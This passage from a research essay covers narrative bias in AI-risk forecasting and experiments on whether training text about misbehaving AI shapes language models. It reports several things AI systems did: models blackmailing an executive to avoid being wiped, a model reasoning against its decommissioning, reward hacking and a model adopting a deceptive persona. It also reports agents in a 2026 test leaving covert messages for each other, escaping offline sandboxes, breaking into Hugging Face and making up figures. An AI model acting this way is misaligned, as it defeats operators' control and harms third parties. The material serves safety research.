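A reader can treat a scenario in the same way, by imagining 100 futures that share its opening and counting how many are left after each step. Suppose that the story has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. After one step 80 futures remain, after two 64, after five about 33, and after ten about 11:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

A reader could therefore find every step likely even though the whole story has only an 11% chance of happening. Even if each step had a 95% chance, the whole story would have a 60% chance.

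A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance, has about an 11% chance of happening as told, but its ending may be much more likely. Some steps are there because a story needs particulars. In a scenario that ends in an AI takeover, for example, it hardly matters which newspaper a whistleblower went to. If the ending needed only three of the ten steps, it would have a 51% chance by this route alone.

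Other routes may lead to the same ending as well. Suppose there are six, each with just a 5% chance, and that they and the original story are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of the seven happens is

1 − (0.893 × 0.95⁶) ≈ 0.34

That is three times the chance of the original story, although none of the additional routes is likely enough to make a convincing story by itself. But assuming that the routes are independent is generous. If every route requires a company to build an AI that it cannot control, adding routes cannot raise the total above the chance of that happening. So a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* has good reason to doubt its plot, but has learned little about the general risk. A defender who lists many routes must still show that they don't all depend on the same doubtful step.

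Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also mislead when someone underestimates the later ones. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be above 50%. Yudkowsky later called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It is tempting for anyone who already thinks a scenario is silly, because almost any event looks improbable when divided into enough stages.

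Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to overestimate the chance of outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and to underestimate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This applies to reassuring stories about AI. If a company's safety plan works only when all ten of its measures succeed, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have, the plan has about an 89% chance of failing. The company can improve those odds by choosing safeguards that back each other up, but readers can't tell whether it has done so from a smooth account of how everything will go right.

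### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about

People who developed the theory of AI risk knew about these problems early. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that if people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they would overestimate the likelihood of events that make a good story. He called this "good-story bias". He asked when the reader had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction would be dull to watch, but it may be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots.

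Bostrom's remedy was to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to exciting ones. He thought this might raise the total estimate of existential risk, since many ways humanity could die out would make poor films. Correcting in this direction is sensible, but he could not say how large the correction should be, and an idea may also be boring because no evidence supports it.

According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, Yudkowsky used that phrase in a talk in 2003. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explains that even a conscientious novelist is a poor forecaster, because a novelist has to choose one possibility instead of dividing belief among several. Yudkowsky parodied a story that keeps several possibilities open, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with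 20%, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

He also worried about the questions that films lead people to ask. Someone who asks whether AIs will keep humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one of an enormous number of possible futures only because a film showed it. Even a well-argued "no" takes time away from likelier dangers. The film also makes people think about a war between two sides, so they ask who would win instead of what kinds of AI are possible.

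Stories affect judgements of AI risk through availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Others estimated fewer than five seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, although these include all the "ing" words. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, just as a robot with a gun is easier to think of than a faulty training procedure. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

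Few viewers believe such films. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series. But viewers still use the films as if they were historical cases from another planet. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same when someone cited a character in a Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants would not make people much cleverer. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of someone who did not exist.

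Bostrom and Yudkowsky both named these errors but still produced memorable stories. Bostrom's 2002 list of disasters includes "something unforeseen" in each of its four categories, so that dangers without a story still get some probability. But his appendix argues for one danger through a chain of eleven links, which he called "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". In the essay where he named the error, Yudkowsky contrasted the robot armies of *The Matrix* with "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers". That image is as vivid as the robots, and it isn't evidence either. He gave arguments for it elsewhere, but readers may remember only the image.

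The paperclip maximizer poses the same problem, because it is much easier to remember than the reasoning about goals behind it. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books, but added that a risk that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one. This is a fair concern about readers of those books. It is harder to tell whether the stories distorted Bostrom's and Tegmark's own estimates of the risk, because nobody has an unbiased estimate to compare them with.

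### Absorbed readers

Psychologists call it "narrative transportation" when a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on a story. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published four experiments on how it changes beliefs. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about the real world matched the story, including their beliefs about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Absorbed readers also noticed fewer parts of the text that seemed false.

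Green and Brock told some readers that the story was true and others that it was fiction, which generally made no difference. This should worry scenario writers who rely on a note saying that their story is not a prediction. In most of the experiments, however, Green and Brock only measured how absorbed readers were, and readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. The fourth experiment is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because some readers were given instructions that made it harder to become absorbed, and their beliefs moved less towards the story.

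### Viewing habits and random assignment

The same difficulty affects research on AI films. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a national survey to relate science fiction viewing to attitudes towards AI. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) similarly relates exposure to news and entertainment about AI to people's expectations. Such links could mean that films change attitudes, that people with certain attitudes choose certain films, or that something else, such as interest in technology, affects both. Only random assignment separates these explanations, because it makes the groups alike on average before anyone reads or watches anything.

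Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter combined both kinds of evidence in a 2018 study, which they summarised for Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had science fiction in mind.

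Across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this is only a correlation. Among the keenest fans, opposition was even stronger when the film questions came first. Because the question order was randomised, this is evidence that the order had an effect, though only in a small part of the sample.

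Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans oppose these weapons mainly out of reasonable concern about the weapons themselves. Their experiment weakens the charge that a frightening label manipulates the public. It cannot show that films have no effect, because it only reminded people of films by listing titles. Such a reminder would change little if everyone in the sample had already absorbed the same picture of killer robots from films they had watched since childhood.

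Newer experiments deal with AI risk directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

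Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that such stories distract people from present harms, as critics had feared they would. In one study, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be, but the effect was of borderline significance and did not recur in the next study. The researchers noticed after the first study that their question about capability was flawed. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating might mean that a reader now expected a catastrophe or only thought one possible.

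Experts may be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers one of four texts: a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; an older warning about technology by the programmer Bill Joy; or a magazine article on AI misuse that did not mention existential risk. The readers' opinions changed slightly or not at all, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effect. Russell's sober summary got the best reception. One expert, asked what was wrong with the assigned reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

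Of the 111 experts who began Field's survey, only 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only a very large difference, about 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The target in *The As-If Machine* (2026) was 300 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Field's result therefore shows that a short scenario did not transform expert opinion, but the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

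*The As-If Machine* also tests stories that an AI adapts to each reader. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive a personalised account of what might have happened, a story by an expert, or an unrelated conversation with the same system, for example about meeting a celebrity. One experiment concerned science funding and the other the security of satellites. The personalised accounts made these distant risks feel closer. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but the method would work for it, and for any other cause whose supporters can afford to use it. How close a risk feels is also a poor guide to its probability, since the system can write an equally personal story about a danger that will never arrive.

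Stories about individual victims also affect how people judge AI risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an honours project, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short text about an AI risk such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each text followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. Concern rose after every text, but significantly more after those about one person. Readers also found these more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. A threat model should give more weight to the statistics, because a reader can learn more about the size of a danger from them than from any single case.

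However, vivid stories don't necessarily favour the most dramatic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. People may find it easier to picture their own child using a chatbot than to picture human extinction. The test compared the messages' potential to win political support, so the ranking is weak evidence of which dangers people thought likely.

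### Possibilities that readers would have missed

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Their flood experiment contains some evidence for this. One group of students gave a 3.1% chance to an earthquake and a flood, while another gave only 2.2% to a flood from any cause, which must be at least as likely. The earthquake story may have made the first group too confident, the second group may have forgotten about earthquakes, or both. The experiment can't show which. If the second group did forget, the story improved people's judgement, provided they then raised their estimate for floods in general.

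In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems", and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "other". Another group saw a diagram with several major causes removed, including ignition faults. That group should have put about 47% under "other" but put only 14% there, which suggests they mostly overlooked the missing causes.

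This is the best argument for using fiction in work on AI risk. A threat model is also a list of ways things might go wrong, and the people who write it cannot easily see what they have left out. A story can add a missing item, such as the Orion's Arm swarm that gets its materials because people find it funny. But the 1978 study used a plain diagram, so an ordinary checklist might reveal the same omissions without the persuasive detail. Fiction would be worth using if it found items that checklist writers overlook, but the experiments above did not test for that.

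Fiction also gives people more examples of bad AI futures than good ones. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often drawing on films, although only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly short and abstract, such as better healthcare or more security.

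Vicsek and Pinter asked separately what the students expected. Most did not expect the films to come true, but thought that milder versions of the same problems might. That is a reasonable way to use a story, and more careful than the habit Yudkowsky complained about. The interviews are weaker evidence that fiction widens the imagination than an experiment would be, because they cannot show what these students would have imagined without *The Matrix*. If anything, the repeated uprisings and machine dictatorships suggest that many people had borrowed the same few ideas.

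Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose a more disciplined use of science fiction. Researchers would simulate a future technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and record what they do. For example, an experiment could put participants in a mock court where an AI recommends the verdict, and vary only whether the judge must explain any disagreement with it. A novelist who changed that rule would also change the plot, so readers could not isolate the rule's effect. Rahwan and colleagues admit that such studies face serious doubts about validity, since people may behave differently when a real verdict sends someone to prison. Even a perfect simulation would show only how people act once such a court exists, not how likely anyone is to build one.

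## What stories about AI do to language models

AI companies train language models on much of the public internet, including science fiction, arguments about it and research papers on how AI might go wrong. If students in Budapest can get their ideas of a bad future from *The Matrix*, a model might learn a pattern for how AIs behave from the same sources. In Gwern's 2022 story, HQU takes on the role of a villain from its training text. Researchers have since looked for similar behavior in real models.

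### How a model could learn the part

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. To predict stories well, it has to learn how different kinds of character tend to act. If a ship's computer finds out that the crew plan to disconnect it, a good guess is that it will resist, because ships' computers in fiction often do. Post-training then teaches the model to answer as one particular character, a helpful assistant.

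But post-training covers only some situations. Suppose a company puts the assistant in charge of its email, and the assistant comes across a plan to replace it. If nothing in post-training resembled this, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs that face replacement.

The assistant character hardly exists in older pretraining text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts stock phrases in several collections of training data. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens, but it occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens in one set of post-training conversations. The older text mostly describes talking machines from the outside, much of it in fiction or speculation.

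The story around a task can also change what a model does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) had AI agents play three investigation games with the same kinds of action but different plots: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. The plot explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as their assigned personalities did. Agents talked to people most in the medical game and ran the most tests in the detective game, and for most models these habits were associated with worse results. The experiment varied only the instructions, so the claim that the habits come from pretraining is an inference.

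In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* under the name TurnTrout. He suggested that training a model to predict text about badly behaved AI might make the model behave badly, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. He wanted AI companies to test it and, if it held up, to change their training data. Kokotajlo asked him to make clear that people should still discuss how AI could go wrong, and Turner added a note advising readers to intervene on training rather than on human conversations.

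Turner noticed that many real failures closely match ones that people had already described online. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he gave three possible reasons. The writers may have been right, researchers may look only for the failures they expect, or the writing may have helped cause the failures. He called this last explanation "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

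### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The versions differed only in what they learned about AI.

The unfiltered version learned from 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then another 50 billion in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses better material. For the filtered version, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or described hostile non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This took out about 9% of the pretraining text. The last two versions kept the ordinary text and added documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs in high-stakes situations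 did something misaligned in one set of documents and behaved well in the other. Both sets included imitation research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, film summaries and passages of science fiction.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its designer's. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated training documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. They held out the other 1,503, adding no matching documents, to see whether the effect would spread.

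The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The "after" columns show the same models after post-training, with no instruction about what sort of assistant to be. The fourth row shows an extra version that received the misalignment documents only in midtraining.

| Training text | Matched, before | Held out, before | Matched, after | Held out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
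| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment documents added late | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Alignment documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The good documents had by far the clearest effect. The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is more impressive than the fall from 45% to 9% on the matched questions, because the model had seen thousands of documents about each matched situation. But the held-out questions still had the same format and concerned familiar subjects such as deception and the pursuit of power.

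The evidence about documents that depict misaligned AI is harder to interpret. Adding them throughout training raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. Guessing would give 50%, so a model with no preference could also score 51%. When the researchers added the documents late in training, the scores were 67% and 60%, which guessing cannot explain. Text about misaligned AI can therefore make a model choose misaligned options more often, at least when training includes a lot of it near the end.

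After post-training, the version with bad documents throughout went from worse than the unfiltered one to better, at 27% against 35% on the matched questions and 19% against 29% on the held-out ones. The version that received the bad documents late stayed worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned early what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it, but they say they have no clear explanation. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so they could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

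The filtered version is the closest example here of a model trained without stories about robots. It made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered version, which supports Turner's hypothesis. But the filter removed news, research and forum posts about AI along with the fiction, so we can't tell whether removing the fiction caused the improvement.

Tice and colleagues tested stories separately, but only stories about good AIs. They rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright works to include a kindly AI, such as a cheerful and steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol. Neither set worked nearly as well as the short documents. The researchers point out that most of a long story is plot, scenery and other people, while the short documents are almost entirely about what an AI does under pressure. Many of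 those documents also show an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, which Huck's companion probably had few chances to do.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic found more use for stories while trying to correct a failure in Claude, its assistant. In a test the company published in 2025, a model handles email for a fictional organisation and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the messages that the organisation is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the man in charge, is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, often threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan.

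In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The company's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills, or safety training might have left a gap that pretraining filled. They came to favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model had to act on its own using tools.

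One piece of evidence came from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI character would. In their view, their safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and a different name weakened the model's connection to that character.

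They next tried to change what the model had learned about AI characters in general. They started with a model that had only been pretrained, then trained it on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. After some ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had not been trained on the stories.

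A larger set combined stories with documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but the drop does not measure the effect of the stories alone. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of those stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration described how the AI handled criticism or set boundaries. The researchers do not know whether these details mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

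Anthropic's results with fiction were better than those of Tice and colleagues. Its stories explained the AI's reasons, whereas Huck's companion was only a supporting character, and its models were far more capable. But fiction was not the most efficient remedy. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, with no AI in danger, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%.

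Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but their experiments did not test this inference. They never trained a model without science fiction or compared the influence of novels with that of news reports and alignment papers. The success of the good stories does not show that science fiction was the source, because the stories could have worked wherever the expectations came from.

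In one transcript from the test, Claude reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests, so it had to prevent this. That is almost exactly Bostrom's argument for why a paperclip maximizer would resist shutdown. A capable planner could work this out from the goal and the emails without having learned anything from HAL, but it could also have learned the argument from Bostrom or the thousands of people who have repeated it. A single transcript isn't enough to tell which happened.

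### Whether the effect lasts

Both studies tested models soon after training, but companies now put models through long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, examines what happens after that. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training that might have hidden the difference.

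On the original two-option questions, the copies scored in the expected order, though closer together than in the first study. The order did not hold on tests less like those questions. Only two of seven chat tests clearly separated the copy trained on good documents from the one trained on bad documents. The copy trained on good documents behaved better on a version of the blackmail test, but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, all three had similar average scores.

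Chat results with either set of documents were as good as or better than with none. OpenAI suggests that either kind of text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that later training can build on it. This resembles the reversal that Tice and colleagues found, and it counts against the simple version of Turner's hypothesis, in which stories of bad AI produce bad AI.

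Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because the companies used different documents and different rewards. Anthropic's documents explained one assistant's character in detail, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with that character. OpenAI's documents described assorted fictional AIs, and its later training rewarded correct answers. A reasonable guess is that pretraining text gives a model initial tendencies that later training can strengthen or weaken.

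Other work is consistent with this picture but does not confirm it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether such effects survive post-training. *Shallow Beliefs* found a different limit in a 2026 experiment, which used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach a 70-billion-parameter model that reward hacking, or cheating to obtain a high score, was compatible with being well aligned. The documents were meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming badly behaved in general, but they did not.

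*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes starting earlier and not using stories. It adds first-person reflections, based on a set of values, to about 10% of pretraining documents. From the beginning, the model learns from a first-person voice with good values instead of from thousands of descriptions of other machines. Post-training later attaches that voice to the assistant.

### Human characters count too

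Removing every robot from the training text might not be enough, because models also learn from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories in which a knowledgeable person gives someone advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking turns rude, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

After this training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave such advice in about 1% of the rude conversations. The stories contained no AI, so the assistant had picked up the habit from human characters, and it applied the habit to new situations in the test conversations.

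A second experiment, with a different model, Kimi K2.6, transferred a preference that no character stated. In some stories, people helped competently with spreadsheets while the narration mentioned their stiff fingers or reluctant pauses. After these stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the body language suggested pleasure.

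The assistant learned more from characters who resembled it. The researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and gave dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. It even learned more from characters who owned mugs and sweatshirts from famous universities than from otherwise identical characters whose mugs and sweatshirts came from less famous universities. In preliminary tests, AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than human characters did.

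This complicates any plan to filter out films like *The Terminator*. A killer robot has little in common with a polite assistant, so it may influence a model much less than a courteous adviser with a hidden grievance. *Story Imprinting* also mentions an earlier study that identified particular training documents that contributed to an AI's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

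The experiments exaggerate the effect of fiction in normal training. A hundred stories among 6,000 is a small fraction, but those 6,000 made up all of the extra training, and the researchers had written them to isolate one habit. In most cases they also trained the model to produce the stories as an assistant answering a request, which may have tied the characters more closely to the assistant. When they mixed stories into text more like pretraining data, one of the effects became much weaker.

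### The case against worrying

Critics have accused the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* of helping to cause the disaster it describes. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which came out before the experiments above, argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining. It points to Claude 4, which usually behaved like the assistant Anthropic had trained and not like a robot from a film. Claude also seemed to share Anthropic's concern for animals, which most writing on the internet lacks. The project expected reasoning training to take up a growing share of computing power, which would further weaken the influence of stories.

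OpenAI's results support that prediction, since reinforcement learning outweighed the documents in most tests. But Claude 4 was a poor example, because it belonged to the same family of models that resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic traced the blackmail to the kind of situation that post-training had not covered. A reader raised this objection under the original post, arguing that a model might return to characters from pretraining in situations far enough from its later training. Good behaviour in ordinary chat is weak evidence against this possibility.

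The project also argues that any single scenario is "a drop in the ocean", because models learn from nearly everything people have written. This is convincing for most novels and essays, but Transformer cites an exception from Anthropic's report on Claude 4. During training, the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because its training data included transcripts from that work. Anthropic needed extra training to remove the behaviour. A single piece of research had visibly affected the model, but its transcripts showed Claude itself reasoning deceptively, and Claude would be less likely to read a novel about an invented robot as a description of itself. The AI Futures Project had mentioned a similar concern about documents that name a specific model.

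The project also argues, rightly, that if bad stories turn out to matter, AI companies should clean their data, since nobody could persuade the whole world to stop discussing the subject. Turner agrees. Companies could remove the stories, or label them as bad examples so that a model learns to tell them from good ones. Removing them has a drawback, because the alignment documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues described temptations in detail, and a model that helps with safety research needs to know how AI can fail.

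The project's last reply is that a company should never be about to switch on a superintelligence whose values depend on old stories. This standard for engineers is hard to dispute, but it does not help with the models that companies already sell, which come from a process that nobody fully understands.

### Publishing good examples

Stories in which AI behaves well should improve models if stories in which it behaves badly can make them worse. The AI Futures Project joked in a post that someone need only give an AI "one million stories" about machines that cooperate with people. Scott Alexander, who helped write the post, later approved a $5,000 grant for an "AI fiction publishing house" to try the idea in earnest. Aaron Silverbook and a partner planned to use AI to generate about five thousand novels in which AI behaves well and the future is good. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands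 of stories from Silverbook and the team at Hyperstition in parts of their midtraining experiments.

The number of stories probably matters less than when they are added to training. Five thousand novels of 100,000 tokens each would total 500 million tokens. That is about as much text as Tice and colleagues added in midtraining, where it had a large effect, and more than 30 times the size of Anthropic's first set of stories. The same novels would make up only 0.005% of a training set with 10 trillion tokens of web text. An author who posts hopeful fiction online for companies to collect is therefore unlikely to influence a model much. A company can generate its own stories and add them at the stage it prefers, as Anthropic does.

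Someone must also decide what counts as behaving well. A careless editor might include CelestAI, from *Friendship is Optimal*, among the good examples because it is attentive to the people it manipulates. By the logic of *Story Imprinting*, CelestAI could be a worse influence than the Terminator because it sounds much more like an assistant. Anthropic's stories avoid part of this problem by following a written constitution, but people can still disagree about how good the constitution is.

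### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments separates science fiction from other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues removed all writing about AI at once, and their synthetic documents mixed fiction with imitation journalism and research. To measure the effect of fiction, researchers would need to describe the same AI doing the same things in a story, a news report and a technical paper, then train otherwise identical models on each. They would also have to test the models as agents after a full course of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI saw the differences disappear under those conditions.

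The literary scholars Roland and So (2026) observe in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that engineers value fiction as training data because they believe it covers every kind of social situation, but that hardly anyone has examined this belief. Their own study concerns BERT, a much older model. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) adds that, for most models, outsiders cannot find out whether a given text was in the training data.

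There is no evidence either way on whether collaborative fiction affects language models. It makes up a tiny share of the training text. A million words of *Project Lawful* would be about 1.3 million tokens, or fewer than three in every million that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining, whereas their synthetic documents made up one in every hundred. Readers' discussions, summaries and jokes would add to the fiction's share, but probably not enough to reach that level.

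The form of the writing might matter more than its length. The encyclopedia entries in Orion's Arm describe what AIs are like without much plot or scenery, so they resemble the short, dense documents that worked better than long stories. Many of these AIs are friendly, but they are also rulers whom nobody can remove. A model trained on the entries might learn that powerful AIs are kind to humans, that powerful AIs should be in charge, or nothing that lasts through further training on mathematics. Researchers could test this with fairly little computation by adding the encyclopedia to a small model's training data late in training, then asking the model how an AI should treat people and whether it should let them switch it off.

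## Fictional threat models compared with real AI failures

Stories have given people a picture of how an AI disaster would unfold. Five assumptions recur in the works described so far, though each has exceptions in the same tradition.

| Assumption | Typical example | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| One system dominates | CelestAI, which takes over everything | The many Minds of the Culture |
| Its goal is fixed from the start | The humanoids' Prime Directive | The rebel probes in *Universal Paperclips* |
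| It rises suddenly | HQU, which escapes during one training run | *AI 2027*, where the rise takes more than two years |
| Its motives are unreadable from below | The archailects | Golem, which lectures people about its reasons |
| Humans are bystanders | The subjects of an archailect | The committee in *AI 2027* |

By late 2026, this picture could be compared with a record of real failures. OpenAI had published 19 incidents by 16 October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and the company often learned of them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its access. In another, a model under test paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes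 one of the less dramatic failures, in which a model could not find earnings figures for a Californian county and made them up.

These incidents differ from the blackmail test, in which researchers wrote the emails that gave the model a motive and an opportunity. Nobody planned the behaviour in OpenAI's reports, though much of it happened during training or testing rather than in customer use. Failures in ordinary use are harder to collect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a model to look for them in users' responses. This presumably works best when the user notices that something is wrong.

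These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI publishes voluntarily and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases, includes only those METR could find. They also can't confirm or refute claims about far stronger systems. Security staff managed to stop an agent, but they might not be able to stop a much cleverer one. The fact that an agent broke into a computer to pass a test is also little reason to expect its successors to want to rule the world.

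### One system or many

The most serious incident took place in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. They found a way to leave each other messages in a store of software packages, got online, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers.

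Some agents searched for passwords while others looked for security flaws or coordinated the rest, and they called themselves a "swarm". One complained that another group's programs were blocking its work and that the group had ignored requests to pause. Other agents read the message board, decided that the activity was unethical and left. Most of the July agents were copies of a single model, but having different tasks and reading different messages was enough to divide them. In 2004, by contrast, Yudkowsky had argued that distant parts of a paperclip-making mind would have no reason to fight.

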